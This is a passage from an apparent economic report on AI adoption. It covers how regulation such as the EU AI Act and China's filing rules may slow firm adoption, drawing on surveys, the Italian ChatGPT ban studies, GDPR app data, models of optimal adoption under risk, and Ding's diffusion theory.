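Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, runs the largest survey of AI adoption. It asks about 157,000 enterprises with at least ten workers whether they use any of a list of AI technologies, such as speech recognition or text generation. According to Eurostat's *Digitalisation in Europe* (2026), 20 per cent used at least one in 2025, up from 13.5 per cent a year earlier. Part of the rise comes from Eurostat adding generative AI to the list in 2025. The share was 17 per cent among firms with 10 to 49 workers and 55 per cent among those with 250 or more. Colajanni (2026), in *The effects of AI on Europe's productivity*, found that smaller firms used AI less than larger ones in every country she examined.

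In a 2025 European Central Bank survey of about 6,000 firms in 12 countries, around 70 per cent reported some use of AI, but only 7 per cent called their use significant (Ferrando, Lamboglia and colleagues, *Adoption and investment in AI across the euro area*). The survey counts experiments, includes firms with fewer than ten workers, and lets respondents judge how intensive their use is. The 20 and 70 per cent figures can both be right, since a firm where two people sometimes ask a chatbot for help may well report using AI in one survey and not in the other.

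AI use has kept growing since the Act began to apply. Statistics Finland's *Of enterprises 55 per cent used artificial intelligence technologies in 2026* (2026) reports that the share of enterprises using AI rose 17 percentage points in a year, to 55 per cent in spring 2026. By then the Act's bans had been in force for a year and its duties on new general-purpose models for more than six months. The Act has therefore not stopped adoption in Finland, but these figures don't show whether the share would have been somewhat higher without it, say 58 per cent.

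### What firms name as obstacles

Both surveys asked firms what limits their use of AI. *Why European businesses are not using AI tools* (Markeviciute, 2026) reports the Eurostat figures below as shares of all firms in each size class. The central bank asked only firms that don't use AI or use it less than significantly.

| Obstacle (per cent of firms naming it) | Eurostat, 50–249 workers | Eurostat, 250 or more | ECB survey |
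|---|---|---|---|
| Lack of skills or expertise | 10.5 | 10.3 | 25 |
| Data protection and privacy | 8.0 | 9.3 | 19 (with ethics) |
| Unclear legal consequences | 7.5 | 8.1 | – |
| Missing or poor data | 6.5 | 6.9 | – |
| Doesn't fit existing systems | 6.4 | 6.0 | 19 |
| Cost | 5.7 | 5.5 | 9 |
| Ethical concerns | 3.5 | 3.4 | (with privacy) |
| Distrust of the results | – | – | 13 |
| Not useful | 2.1 | 1.6 | 16 |

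Lack of skills is the top barrier to AI adoption in both surveys. Legal concerns come second, ahead of cost, which gives some support to those who blame regulation. But much of the legal concern is about privacy law, which predates the AI Act. "Unclear legal consequences" could refer to the AI Act, copyright, or liability when a chatbot gives a customer bad advice.

In the Eurostat data, 11 per cent of EU enterprises have considered AI and still don't use it. The AI Council at BCCI points out that 70 per cent of these firms cite missing expertise, 54 per cent legal uncertainty and 53 per cent data protection. The firms citing legal uncertainty therefore make up about 6 per cent of all enterprises. If all of them adopted AI, the EU's share would rise from 20 to about 26 per cent, but most of them probably lack expertise too, so many would not. The remaining 69 per cent of enterprises neither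 use AI nor have ever considered it. The details of the AI Act are unlikely to have put them off, although a general impression that AI is legally risky might have.

Among firms that had considered AI, the share citing legal uncertainty also barely changed as the first rules took effect, from 52.5 per cent in 2024 to 53.6 per cent in 2025. The share citing data protection worries rose more, from 48.8 to 52.7 per cent.

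*Artificial Intelligence* (Cette, Nicoletti and Vernerey, 2026), a working paper that the Productivity Institute published in August, examines which obstacles go together with low AI use. It compares 24 industries in 15 EU countries in 2021, 2023, 2024 and 2025, for a total of 1,400 observations. It groups the obstacles into cost, "mismatch" (missing skills or data, unsuitable systems, no obvious use) and "personal" concerns (legal uncertainty, privacy and ethics). It measures AI use as the share of firms using at least three AI technologies. All variables are in standard deviations, a measure of how widely industries and countries differ.

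In 2025, an industry one standard deviation worse on mismatch had a share of heavy users 0.27 standard deviations lower, other things equal. The effect of legal and ethical concerns was indistinguishable from zero. On average from 2021 to 2024, legal and ethical concerns were associated with 0.16 standard deviations less use and cost with 0.11 less, while mismatch made no clear difference. Cette and colleagues interpret this as a normal sequence in which firms first hesitate over whether they are allowed to use a new technology and later discover that they don't know how. If that is right, legal concerns held back some early adoption in Europe, at a time when the Act was mostly still a proposal.

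The findings call for caution because the obstacles tend to occur together, which makes their effects hard to separate. When the researchers entered the items within a group individually, none had a clear effect alongside the others. Firms can also discover obstacles by using AI. Denmark leads the EU in adoption, yet its medium-sized firms complain most about lack of expertise.

The same study does link some regulation to lower AI use. Strict rules on hiring and firing were associated with less AI use in industries where many workers change jobs, as were competition rules for digital markets in industries that rely heavily on digital skills. But the measure of digital-market rules dates from 2018, before the Commission proposed the AI Act, and the study describes the digital-market result as only indicative.

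Firms rank the obstacles to AI adoption differently when asked other questions. The Brussels Times' *EU firms embrace AI tools, but trust in workforce decisions falters* (2026) reports that high costs and skill shortages were the main obstacles in a Eurobarometer poll of smaller and mid-sized firms. In that poll, 42 per cent of firms used AI or "algorithmic management", which is software that helps to organise staff. Of those users, 36 per cent monitored performance and productivity with it. The Act's high-risk level includes AI for managing workers, so some of these firms will face new duties in December 2027. Many of them probably won't have heard of the duties by then.

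Besides law and skills, a mistaken view of competitors also holds back AI adoption. Ferrando and colleagues found that about 80 per cent of firms underestimate how many of their competitors have invested in AI. When researchers told a random selection of firms the actual figure, those firms raised their planned rate of AI investment by nearly 2 percentage points.

### Can the Act explain low adoption?

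AI adoption varies widely within the EU. According to Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus firms slow to adopt AI despite steady improvement* (2025), 42.0 per cent of Danish firms used AI in 2025, 37.8 per cent of Finnish ones, 8.4 per cent of Polish ones and 5.2 per cent of Romanian ones. The same AI Act applies in all four countries, so it can't explain the eightfold gap between Denmark and Romania unless Romanian firms fear it far more, and survey answers don't suggest that they do. In the central bank's survey, firms in the countries with the most non-users, Italy and Ireland, named data, privacy and ethics less often (16 per cent) than those in the countries with the fewest (18 per cent). Bulgarian firms, which have the third-lowest adoption rate, report slightly less legal uncertainty than the EU average.

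The Act could still have lowered adoption in every country at once. If it had cut adoption by a fifth everywhere, the rates without it would have been 52.5 per cent in Denmark and 6.5 per cent in Romania, and Denmark's rate would still be eight times Romania's. Comparing member states could not detect such an effect. The Productivity Institute study could not detect it either, because its method subtracts whatever is common to all countries in a given year, which would include a uniform effect of the Act.

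Comparing Europe with the United States doesn't settle whether the AI Act has slowed adoption. The Next Web, in *Why EU business AI adoption is rising and still not catching up*, argues that scarce capital and skills hold Europe back more than the Act does, and notes that American firms drew about three-quarters of the world's AI venture capital in 2025. That funding gap explains why Europe builds fewer AI companies better than it explains why existing businesses don't use AI. Ferrando and colleagues also cite a survey in which about 70 per cent of firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia used some AI, much the same as in the euro area. If the Act holds Europe back, the effect is more likely to show in how intensively firms use AI than in whether they use it at all.

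Isolating the Act's effect would require comparing AI adoption over time, inside and outside the EU, in uses the high-risk duties cover and uses they don't. Hiring and marketing make a suitable pair, since many firms use AI for both and only hiring is high-risk. In an invented example, the share of EU firms using AI in hiring rises from 8 to 12 per cent between 2027 and 2029, while the share using it in marketing rises from 20 to 28 per cent, so hiring grows by 4 points less. In Britain, hiring rises from 8 to 14 per cent and marketing from 20 to 28, a gap of 2 points. The other 2 points of the EU gap are a fair estimate of how much the Act slowed the adoption of AI in hiring.

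Eurostat already asks firms what they use AI for, which provides half of the data for this comparison. Comparable data from countries outside the Act are harder to get. Norway and Iceland answer the same survey, but they belong to the European Economic Area and are due to adopt the Act too. Britain uses its own survey questions. Eurostat's AI figures also start only in 2021, the year the Commission proposed the Act, so there is no long record from before firms could have begun to worry about it.

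Firms outside the EU have started to follow the rules too, which makes the comparison harder still. The Act covers foreign providers if people in the EU use their systems' results. A British maker of hiring software with German customers will have to meet the high-risk duties and may well sell the same version at home. In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon, all American, signed the Commission's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, though Meta refused. The code's risk assessments examine the model itself, and these companies sell largely the same models everywhere. Legal scholars call this spread of EU rules the "Brussels effect". If British hiring software also becomes slower and more expensive because of the Act, the gap between the two countries shrinks, and a comparison would understate the Act's burden. European firms would also be at less of a disadvantage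 against foreign competitors than the text of the law suggests.

Even this imperfect test will have to wait for the first Eurostat survey after the high-risk duties for hiring begin, which will be the 2028 survey if Eurostat keeps to its annual schedule.

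## What a delay in adoption costs

Nobody can yet measure how much the AI Act has slowed adoption in Europe, or how much the filing procedure has slowed it in China. But simple arithmetic gives the cost of a slowdown of any assumed size, which helps assess the claim that less use of AI means less economic growth. The cost depends mostly on the kind of slowdown.

### The adoption curve

New technologies tend to spread along an S-shaped curve. Adoption is slow while few people have seen the technology work, then fast, then slow again when only the reluctant are left. The economist Zvi Griliches fitted such a curve to the spread of hybrid corn among American farmers in 1957. The usual formula is

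s(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t0)))

where s(t) is the share of potential users who have adopted by time t, and e is the constant 2.718. K is the final share, or ceiling. The speed is r, and t0 is the midpoint, the date when adoption reaches half of K.

The formula follows from assuming that adoption grows at the rate ds/dt = r × s × (1 − s/K). This rate depends on the number of current users (s), because others learn from them, and on the share of eventual users who have not yet adopted (1 − s/K).

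State control can change any of the three numbers. Waiting for approval before launch makes t0 later. Paperwork for every buyer lowers r. A rule that forbids some uses, or makes them too expensive for small firms, lowers K.

Suppose, for illustration, that 1 per cent of firms use AI today, the ceiling is 60 per cent and r is 1.0 a year. Suppose also that AI adds 3 per cent to yearly gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything a country produces, once adoption reaches the ceiling, and that until then the gain is proportional to the percentage of firms using AI. The table shows that percentage without control and under three kinds of control.

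| Year | No control | Everything six months later | Slower spread (r = 0.8) | Ceiling one-tenth lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 6.7 | 4.2 | 4.6 | 6.0 |
| 4 | 28.8 | 21.6 | 17.6 | 26.0 |
| 6 | 52.3 | 48.3 | 40.4 | 47.1 |
| 8 | 58.8 | 58.1 | 54.6 | 53.0 |
| 10 | 59.8 | 59.7 | 58.8 | 53.9 |

A six-month delay moves the whole curve to the right, so the country loses half a year of the full benefit. At 3 per cent of GDP a year, that is 1.5 per cent of one year's GDP. The loss is spread over the years when adoption is rising, and then it stops.

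A ceiling one-tenth lower permanently costs 0.3 per cent of GDP a year. After five years at full adoption, about nine years from the start of the example, it has cost as much in total as the six-month delay, and after that it costs more.

If r is lower, the country reaches the same adoption ceiling later. Starting from 1 per cent, adoption takes about 4.1 years to reach half the ceiling when r is 1.0 and about 5.1 years when r is 0.8. This delay costs the country about one year of the full benefit, or about 3 per cent of one year's GDP.

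Early adoption figures would mislead a government trying to tell which of these changes it had caused. The lower ceiling causes the largest loss in the long run, but in year 2 it is the hardest to see (6.0 per cent of firms against 6.7), while the six-month delay looks much worse. Rising adoption in the EU is therefore not very reassuring, since adoption can rise even if its ceiling is lower.

The example also assumes that AI raises GDP to a higher level once. If AI raises the growth rate instead, a delay costs more. If it adds 0.6 percentage points to growth every year, a country that starts six months late will have a GDP about 0.3 per cent lower in every later year than it would have been, for as long as the extra growth lasts. A one-off delay then costs as much as a permanently lower ceiling. A control that reaches only some uses costs less. If half the benefit comes from tools that firms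 run for their own staff, which China's filing rules exempt, a six-month wait for public products costs 0.75 per cent of a year's GDP.

### Italy without ChatGPT

Italians had no ChatGPT for four weeks in spring 2023, which let economists test what access to AI is worth. Neighbouring countries kept it, so researchers could measure the change in Italy and subtract the change elsewhere over the same days. This method, called difference-in-differences, should remove the effect of anything that influenced all the countries alike, such as the approach of Easter.

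*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) found that Italy's ChatGPT ban cut output by 50 per cent, but only for two business days and only among programmers who listed an employer or other organisation. The paper followed more than 8,000 users in Italy, Austria and France of GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. It measured output by releases, which are finished versions of a program that other people can install. On an average day, about 24 in every 1,000 users who listed an organisation published a release, and the ban cut that number by about 12. Broader measures of coding activity showed no clear change, and users who listed no organisation showed no clear change on any measure.

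Kreitmeir and Raschky replaced that paper with a larger study, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which compared over 36,000 GitHub users in Italy, Austria, France and Spain on four working days before the ban and four after it. This time they found no significant effect on overall output, though Italians closed fewer "issues", the bug reports and requests attached to a project. Less experienced users, those who had joined GitHub in 2017 or later, did better without ChatGPT. Their chance of producing something on a given day rose by about 2 percentage points, from a base of 23%, and project owners accepted more of their proposed changes. Kreitmeir and Raschky suspect that ChatGPT had been giving beginners wrong answers they couldn't spot, though they concede that it may just have been a distraction.

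*Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) reached nearly the opposite conclusion about the same ban. The study followed 88,022 GitHub users in Italy, France and Portugal for 16 weeks and counted new projects, code changes and proposed changes. Italian users' output fell 6.4 per cent during the ban and returned to its earlier level afterwards. Output from the newest quarter of users fell 15.2 per cent and had not fully recovered four weeks later.

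Bonabi and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the earlier study's short window, but that can't be the whole explanation. Their separate estimate for the first week of the ban in their data, 1 to 7 April, covers nearly the same days that Kreitmeir and Raschky examined, and it shows output down 7.9 per cent. Bonabi and colleagues counted every action, while Kreitmeir and Raschky mainly recorded whether a user had done anything that day, but Kreitmeir and Raschky say their results held up when they used counts too. The studies also used different comparison countries and defined beginners differently. Until someone reconciles them, the effect on beginners could be positive or negative.

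The alternatives available to Italians also matter. Kreitmeir and Raschky write that two rival chatbots, Claude and Bard, were still accessible. Bonabi and colleagues date Claude's European launch to May 2024 and Bard's to July 2023, both after the ban, and seem to be right about Bard at least. GitHub Copilot, which completes code as a programmer types, kept working throughout. Output fell 5.2 per cent in projects written in languages that Copilot fully supported and 8.5 per cent in projects written in languages it didn't support. Bonabi and colleagues treat these falls as similar, and they are hard to tell apart statistically. But a smaller fall in the supported languages is what one would expect if some programmers had switched to Copilot.

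Others evaded the ban. Searches for virtual private networks (VPNs), which let a user appear to be in another country, jumped in Italy within days. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) adds that some of the developers may never have used ChatGPT. The studies therefore probably understate what ChatGPT was worth to those who relied on it and lost access.

Even the larger estimate, a fall of 6.4 per cent for four weeks, comes to only about 0.5 per cent of a year's output, and it covers one occupation that was unusually quick to take up the tool. ChatGPT was only four months old, and few firms could have built much around it. Cutting off a model that already runs inside a company's ordering or accounting system would presumably do more damage per day.

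Investors reacted more strongly to the ban than the programmers' output would suggest. Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, found that shares of the Italian firms most exposed to the technology underperformed those of less exposed firms by around 9 per cent during the ban. Lost work can't explain a gap that large, because a company valued at 15 times its yearly profit would lose only about 0.5 per cent of its value if it made no profit for four weeks. Either investors feared a long ban, perhaps with others to follow, or something else was depressing those shares. If it was fear, the threat of control can cost investors far more than the control itself, at least on paper and for a while.

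*The impact of generative AI on information processing* (2025), by the same researchers, reports that Italian analysts issued fewer earnings forecasts during the ban than foreign analysts covering the same companies, and that forecasts became less accurate. The gap between buying and selling prices for shares also widened, a sign of a less efficient market.

### Apps after the privacy regulation

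The Italian ban ended too soon to show how a lasting rule affects the number of products on offer. The EU's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), is a better case because it has applied since 25 May 2018 to every app developer with users in the EU.

Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store between July 2016 and October 2019. When the GDPR took effect, more than a third of the available apps disappeared, and the rate of new arrivals fell by 47.2 per cent. Using a model of the app market, they estimated that the lower rate of arrival would reduce consumer surplus, the value users get from apps beyond what they pay for them, by 32 per cent in the long run.

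Janßen and colleagues argue that losing a third of all apps is harmful even if most of them were junk, because nobody knows in advance which apps will succeed. If developers could predict success, a new cost would deter only the apps that hardly anyone wanted. But the number of new apps that reached 10,000 or 100,000 installations within a year fell nearly as much as the total. If the same is true of AI, a compliance cost would also eliminate some of the best products before anyone had discovered their value.

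A response from the University of Oxford (2022) disputes that the GDPR was the cause. Google had announced in December 2017 that it would remove apps not updated for recent versions of its phone software, the first such removal in the store's ten years. The number of apps in the store fell by more than 116,000 in a single day at the end of March 2018, almost two months before the GDPR applied. Apple's store, which had always removed outdated apps and is also subject to the GDPR, lost only about a tenth of its apps over the following quarters, much the same as before. Google was also changing how it reviewed apps and ranked them in searches, which could explain part of the fall in new apps.

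The objection is strong against the claim about exits and somewhat weaker against the claim about new apps. Janßen and colleagues judged that Google's policy changes came too early or too late to matter, but they had no group of apps outside the law for comparison, since the GDPR covers anybody who handles EU residents' data. Their more direct evidence is a survey of 650 German developers in October 2019. One in seven said they had taken an app off the market because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven said they had decided against launching an app they had already developed. The survey covered only developers still in business, so these shares may be too low. They still suggest that the law removed products, though probably far fewer than a third.

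### Firms that follow their neighbours

The adoption curve assumes that users learn from other users. This seems to hold for AI, since European firms planned to invest more in it after researchers told them how many of their competitors had already done so. In *Innovation without borders?*, a European Central Bank working paper, Baumann, Cullen and colleagues used an experiment of this kind with 3,316 firms in late 2025 to find out which firms' example influences others. They gave half the firms separate figures for similar firms at home and in Germany, France and Italy, then asked every firm about its expectations for the next year, including the share of its investment that would go to AI.

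When a firm expected one percentage point more of its domestic peers to invest in AI, it raised the AI share of its own planned investment by 0.57 points. Expecting more foreign peers to invest had no significant effect. Baumann and colleagues suggest that firms don't want to fall behind their competitors, who are mainly in the same country, and that they learn more from domestic firms about whether AI would pay in their own conditions. The effect was stronger in less concentrated domestic markets, which fits the competition explanation.

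A national delay could therefore multiply. If a rule makes some French firms put off AI, other French firms see fewer peers investing and put it off as well, and seeing German firms invest does little to change this. The size of the multiplication is unknown. It can't be calculated as 1 / (1 − 0.57), or about 2.3 times the original delay, because that formula needs the same quantity on both sides, and the 0.57 links the share of firms that invest at all to the share of a firm's budget that goes to AI. Firms were also reporting plans in a survey, and they may not spend what they said they would.

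Correcting firms' beliefs about their competitors costs almost nothing, so a government that wants control could in principle recover part of the loss caused by a rule that delays adoption by publishing accurate adoption figures.

### When a delay is worth paying for

A delay is worthwhile if it prevents more harm than it causes. On the illustrative figures above, a six-month delay costs 1.5 per cent of a year's GDP. If a disaster would cost 30 per cent of a year's GDP, the delay breaks even when it makes the disaster five percentage points less likely (0.05 × 30 = 1.5), but it is hard to know whether waiting changes the odds at all.

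The best-known model of this choice is in Acemoglu and Lensman's *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024). Each sector of the economy uses either an old technology or a new one that improves faster. If the new technology turns out to be dangerous, a disaster arrives at a random time, and after that every sector using it suffers damage each year in proportion to the technology's power. Some sectors can't return to the old technology. For example, schools may be unable to give up chatbots even after it becomes clear that they harm learning.

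Society doesn't know at first whether the technology is dangerous, but it learns by waiting. Each year without a disaster makes it a little more confident. In the simplest version, a sector should switch to the new technology only when

Q_N − Q_O > μλη × [Q_O / (ρ − g_O) + (δ − 1) × Q_N / (ρ − g_N)]

Q_N and Q_O are a sector's yearly output with the new and old technology, so the left side is the sector's gain this year from switching. On the right, μ is the current probability that the technology is dangerous, λ is the yearly rate at which the disaster arrives if it is, and η is the chance that the sector can't switch back. Their product is the risk of being trapped. The bracket is a trapped sector's permanent loss, which is the old technology's output plus the damage, less what the new technology still produces. The damage is δ times the new technology's output. The discount rate ρ measures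 how much less society values next year's output than this year's, and g_O and g_N are the growth rates for the old and new technology.

Acemoglu and Lensman assume an initial 20 per cent chance that the technology is dangerous, twice the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts. If it is dangerous, the disaster arrives after 20 years on average and does damage worth one to five times a sector's output. Half the sectors that use the technology cannot stop using it. The old technology grows 2 per cent a year, and the discount rate is 4 per cent. Under these assumptions, the best path to full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology grows 2.6 per cent a year, and almost 60 years if it grows 3.8 per cent.

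In the model, a faster-growing technology should spread more slowly, partly because the damage grows along with the technology. The model accounts for this by dividing the damage by ρ − g_N, which is 0.014 for the slower technology and 0.002 for the faster one, so the same yearly loss counts about 71 times over for the slower technology and 500 times over for the faster one. The gains of a fast-growing technology also lie so far in the future that a few years' delay hardly reduces them. With these numbers, the first sectors should adopt the faster technology after about 9 years and the slower one after about 18, but by year 40 only about 30 per cent of sectors should be using the faster technology, compared with about 78 per cent for the slower one. This result depends on very large damages. Where damage is smaller than what the technology produces, faster growth speeds up the best path of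 adoption.

In the model, private firms adopt too early because they bear only part of the damage. A tax that differs by sector would correct this exactly. A cruder policy, which Acemoglu and Lensman call a regulatory sandbox, lets low-damage sectors choose freely and keeps high-damage ones from using the technology until a set date. They prove that some policy of this kind is always better than no regulation, as long as firms bear less than the full damage in every sector. They also see it as a justification for the AI Act's risk-based approach.

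The 40 and 60 years are not forecasts, and Acemoglu and Lensman say the right values are very uncertain. The model also has only one society, so it leaves out what rival states do while that society waits. Its most disputable assumption is that learning happens as time passes, whether or not anyone uses the technology.

### Learning by waiting and learning by use

Gans (2025), in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, assumes that evidence of harm comes only from real use. He calls Acemoglu and Lensman's opposite assumption "lab learning". A summary from Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence* lists misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers as harms that are hard to assess without real deployment.

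Gans's model has two periods. In the first, a planner chooses how widely to adopt AI, and wider adoption makes any harm more likely to become apparent. In the second, the planner can react. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI yields a benefit of 1 per period and, if harmful, causes damage of 4. The chance that it is harmful is 30 per cent, and the second period counts for 0.9 as much as the first.

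The planner should adopt AI at once, even though the expected result in the first period is a loss (1 − 0.3 × 4 = −0.2). Full adoption reveals whether AI is harmful, which a ban would not. If AI proves harmful, the planner withdraws it and loses nothing more. If it proves harmless, which has a 70 per cent chance, the country gains 1 in the second period. The expected discounted value of that gain is 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63, so the expected total is 0.63 − 0.2 = 0.43.

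The result changes if the planner can't withdraw AI. Full adoption then has an expected value of −0.2 in each period, or −0.38 in total, and the best choice with these numbers is not to adopt. If the chance of harm is 20 per cent instead of 30, the best choice is to adopt AI for about two-thirds of uses in the first period and extend it if nothing goes wrong. Gans agrees there is a case for caution when adoption is irreversible, even though he thinks use is the only way to learn.

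Whether a delay produces useful evidence depends on the harm. A laboratory can test whether a model helps someone write an attack on a power grid, and it should do so before release. But no laboratory can test how ten years of chatbot use affects the way children learn to write, and a government that delays chatbots for six months will learn little about it. *Radical Optionality*, an essay on governing AI, also points out that advances in AI capabilities now take months, so evidence about one model may be out of date by the time a government acts on it.

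Testing a system before its wider release is a middle course between delay and a general launch. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023) include such testing in their analysis in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, and argue that an unregulated market is unlikely to deal with the risks of AI as well as society would want. A trial with a few thousand users gives some of the evidence that Gans wants and traps far fewer people than a general launch.

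Whether adoption is reversible depends partly on how a company deploys its model. A hosted model is close to Gans's reversible case, although customers who have reorganised their work around it may be slow to recover if they lose it. An open-weight model is his irreversible case. The argument for delaying release is therefore much stronger for open weights than for a chatbot on a company's own servers, provided that the government uses the time to test for problems a laboratory can detect.

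## Whether slower adoption makes a country weaker

If AI lifts GDP once, by 3 per cent, a country that delays adoption by six months loses about 1.5 per cent of one year's output, which would hardly change its rank among the great powers. The case that slower adoption weakens a country therefore depends on the damage lasting. The best-known argument that it would last comes from the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, who argues in *China's AI Implementation Gap* that, over decades, power goes to the countries that spread a new technology most widely, whoever invented it.

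### Ding's argument

General-purpose technologies improve steadily and are widely used, but Ding starts from a third trait, which is that their benefits depend on further inventions in the industries that adopt them. Electricity raised productivity only after engineers improved power generation, factories reorganised and households could buy refrigerators and washing machines. A country that uses such a technology in only two or three sectors misses most of the gain.

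His next premise is that countries differ in their ability to spread technology, which he calls diffusion capacity. He distinguishes it from innovation capacity, the ability to make breakthroughs. The two often go together because the inventing country has a head start, but they can diverge because diffusion depends on trade, on links between universities and firms, and on how many people have the skills to apply the technology. In testimony to a US congressional commission, *China's Challenges and Capabilities in Human Capital for General-Purpose Technologies*, Ding (2023) cites an estimate that 93 per cent of productivity growth in rich countries comes from knowledge that originated abroad. He also cites a study in which measures of how widely information about new products circulated tracked later productivity better than patents and research spending did. He concludes that training many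 ordinary AI engineers, for instance in community colleges, may matter as much as training the best experts.

The last premise is that a country that keeps growing faster than its rivals eventually overtakes them. If AI adds 0.6 percentage points to growth every year, a country that misses the extra growth for 30 years ends up about 16 per cent poorer than it would have been, while a six-month delay leaves it only about 0.3 per cent poorer. Ding's theory therefore supports objections to controls that slow adoption year after year, but gives little support to complaints about a single delay.

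### The historical cases

Ding's main example is the period from 1870 to 1914, when the United States grew faster than Britain and Germany. Ding says the United States rose by adapting machine tools to almost every branch of industry, which let factories make interchangeable parts, and not by leading the new electrical and chemical industries.

Good Authority's *Who will win the AI race?* (2025) lists Britain, the United States, Germany and Japan as the countries that Ding's book, *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, draws on. Ding adds the Soviet Union in his testimony. He argues that outside analysts overrated Soviet technology after the Second World War because they looked at what Soviet scientists could invent and paid too little attention to how slowly the rest of the economy adopted their inventions.

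In the 1980s many people expected Japan to overtake the United States in information technology, but it didn't. The Oxford scholars Carl Frey and Michael Osborne, whom Ding quotes as an example of the view he rejects, attribute this to Japan's failure to produce radical breakthroughs in computing. Ding attributes it to diffusion, as he does in his other cases. Both explanations fit the outcome, which makes it hard to choose between them.

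A handful of cases can't prove much, and each country differed from its rivals in many ways. The United States of 1900, for example, had a large, fast-growing population and a huge home market. Ding also knew which technology had turned out to matter, while an observer in 1880 might well have picked chemicals. The cases make a good argument that inventing first isn't enough, but they are weaker evidence that wide adoption decides the result.

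### China's diffusion deficit

Ding applied the theory to China using indicators from the World Intellectual Property Organization's 2020 Global Innovation Index. He counted some, such as the quality of a country's top three universities, as innovation capacity and others, such as links between businesses and universities, as diffusion capacity. China's average world rank was 13.8 on innovation and 47.2 on diffusion, while the United States averaged 11.9 and 26.9. Both countries ranked lower on diffusion, but the difference was more than twice as large for China.

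China also trailed the United States on other measures. In 2018 over 85 per cent of American firms used cloud computing, more than double the Chinese rate. On an international index of access to information technology, China ranked 83rd, 67 places behind the United States. Ding also counted 29 universities in China and 159 in the United States with at least one researcher who had published at a leading AI conference.

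Ding blames the state for part of this. China's internet censorship and its rules on keeping data in the country made it hard for small businesses to use foreign cloud services or reach files stored abroad. He expected similar trouble with generative AI, because a chatbot that will write about anything fits poorly with strict political censorship. The government relaxed some of its draft rules before they took effect, but he still thought its overall approach might slow the spread of AI.

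The finding relies on old data, including an index from 2020 and some figures from 2018 or earlier, and Ding used his own judgement to split the indicators into two kinds. Ding (2023), in *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI*, testimony to a Senate committee, repeated a judgement he had made with Helen Toner and Jenny Xiao that Chinese language models trailed their foreign competitors by years. He told the senators that claims about American regulation letting China race ahead "do not hold water". Kimi K3's place near the top of coding tests in 2026 makes the judgement about Chinese models harder to hold with confidence. But if the two countries' models are close, each country's ability to spread its models matters more, so the diffusion part of his argument has become more important.

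### Two counts of China's AI users

Ding's figures were compiled before most Chinese people had used a chatbot. According to Xinhua's *China's internet user base hits 1.125 billion as AI adoption surges* (2026), 602 million people in China used generative AI by December 2025. They made up 42.8 per cent of the population, up 25.2 percentage points in a year. Xinhua's *Generative AI users in China exceed 700 million* (2026) put the share above 50 per cent at the end of June 2026. Both reports rely on data from the China Internet Network Information Center, a state body that answers to the CAC, which runs the filing procedure.

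Microsoft's estimate for China is far lower than the official count. Campus Technology's *AI Adoption Is Surging, but Infrastructure and Language Gaps Persist* (2026) gives Microsoft's 2025 figures as 15.4 per cent for China and 26.3 per cent for the United States. The official count for the end of that year would instead put China ahead of any figure Microsoft has published for the United States.

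The Chinese center has traditionally interviewed a sample of residents aged six and over by telephone and scaled up their answers. Wang (2026) calls the June total an estimate in the news agency report *我国生成式人工智能用户规模突破7亿人*. The percentage is a share of the whole population. If 1.125 billion internet users are 80.1 per cent of the population, the population is about 1.4 billion, and 602 million is about 43 per cent of that.

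According to Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026), Microsoft estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 who use generative AI by logging whether they have visited any of 19 AI tools. One visit in the period is enough to count. Microsoft can see visits mainly on Windows desktops and tablets, and it scales the result up to cover phones using each country's mix of devices.

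Several things pull the two numbers apart:

- Microsoft's figure for China covers the first half of 2025, and the official share was only 17.6 per cent at the end of 2024, so part of the gap is a matter of dates.
- Many Chinese people use AI only on a phone, where Microsoft sees least. It also warns that its coverage is thin in parts of China.
- The 19 tools include DeepSeek, Baidu's Ernie Bot and Alibaba's Qwen, but leave out Kimi and Doubao, a very popular chatbot from TikTok's owner, ByteDance.
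- A person answering a survey may count the AI built into a search engine or a phone, which Microsoft's method would miss.

The difference in base has the opposite effect. Microsoft's base is people aged 15 to 64, who make up about seven in ten Chinese people. If nine in ten of the 602 million users are in that age group, the official figure on Microsoft's base would be about 55 per cent.

The Chinese government and Microsoft both have a stake in their adoption figures, since the government has a target to meet and Microsoft sells AI. Microsoft's figure for China is probably much too low because Microsoft can't see all AI use there. The official figure is probably closer to the share of people who have used generative AI at all, though it may be too high. Either way, use in China grew fast while the filing procedure was in force. By the official count, growth may have slowed from an average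 of 12.6 percentage points per half-year in 2025 to somewhat over 7 in the first half of 2026. Adoption could be starting to level off, since a fifth of the population is not online.

### Comparing countries

Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) ranks the leading economies by the share of working-age people who used generative AI. Microsoft's method is more reliable where most people use Windows and Western chatbots. The table shows some of the ranked economies.

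| Economy | Second half of 2025 (%) | First quarter of 2026 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 64.0 | 70.1 |
| Singapore | 60.9 | 63.4 |
| France | 44.0 | 47.8 |
| United Kingdom | 38.9 | 42.2 |
| South Korea | 30.7 | 37.1 |
| United States | 28.3 | 31.3 |
| Denmark | 28.7 | 31.2 |
| Poland | 28.5 | 31.0 |

The order hardly changed in the second quarter. The Thai news agency InfoQuest (2026) reports 73.3 per cent for the Emirates, and ITHome's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026) reports 33.0 per cent for the United States, which stayed in 21st place.

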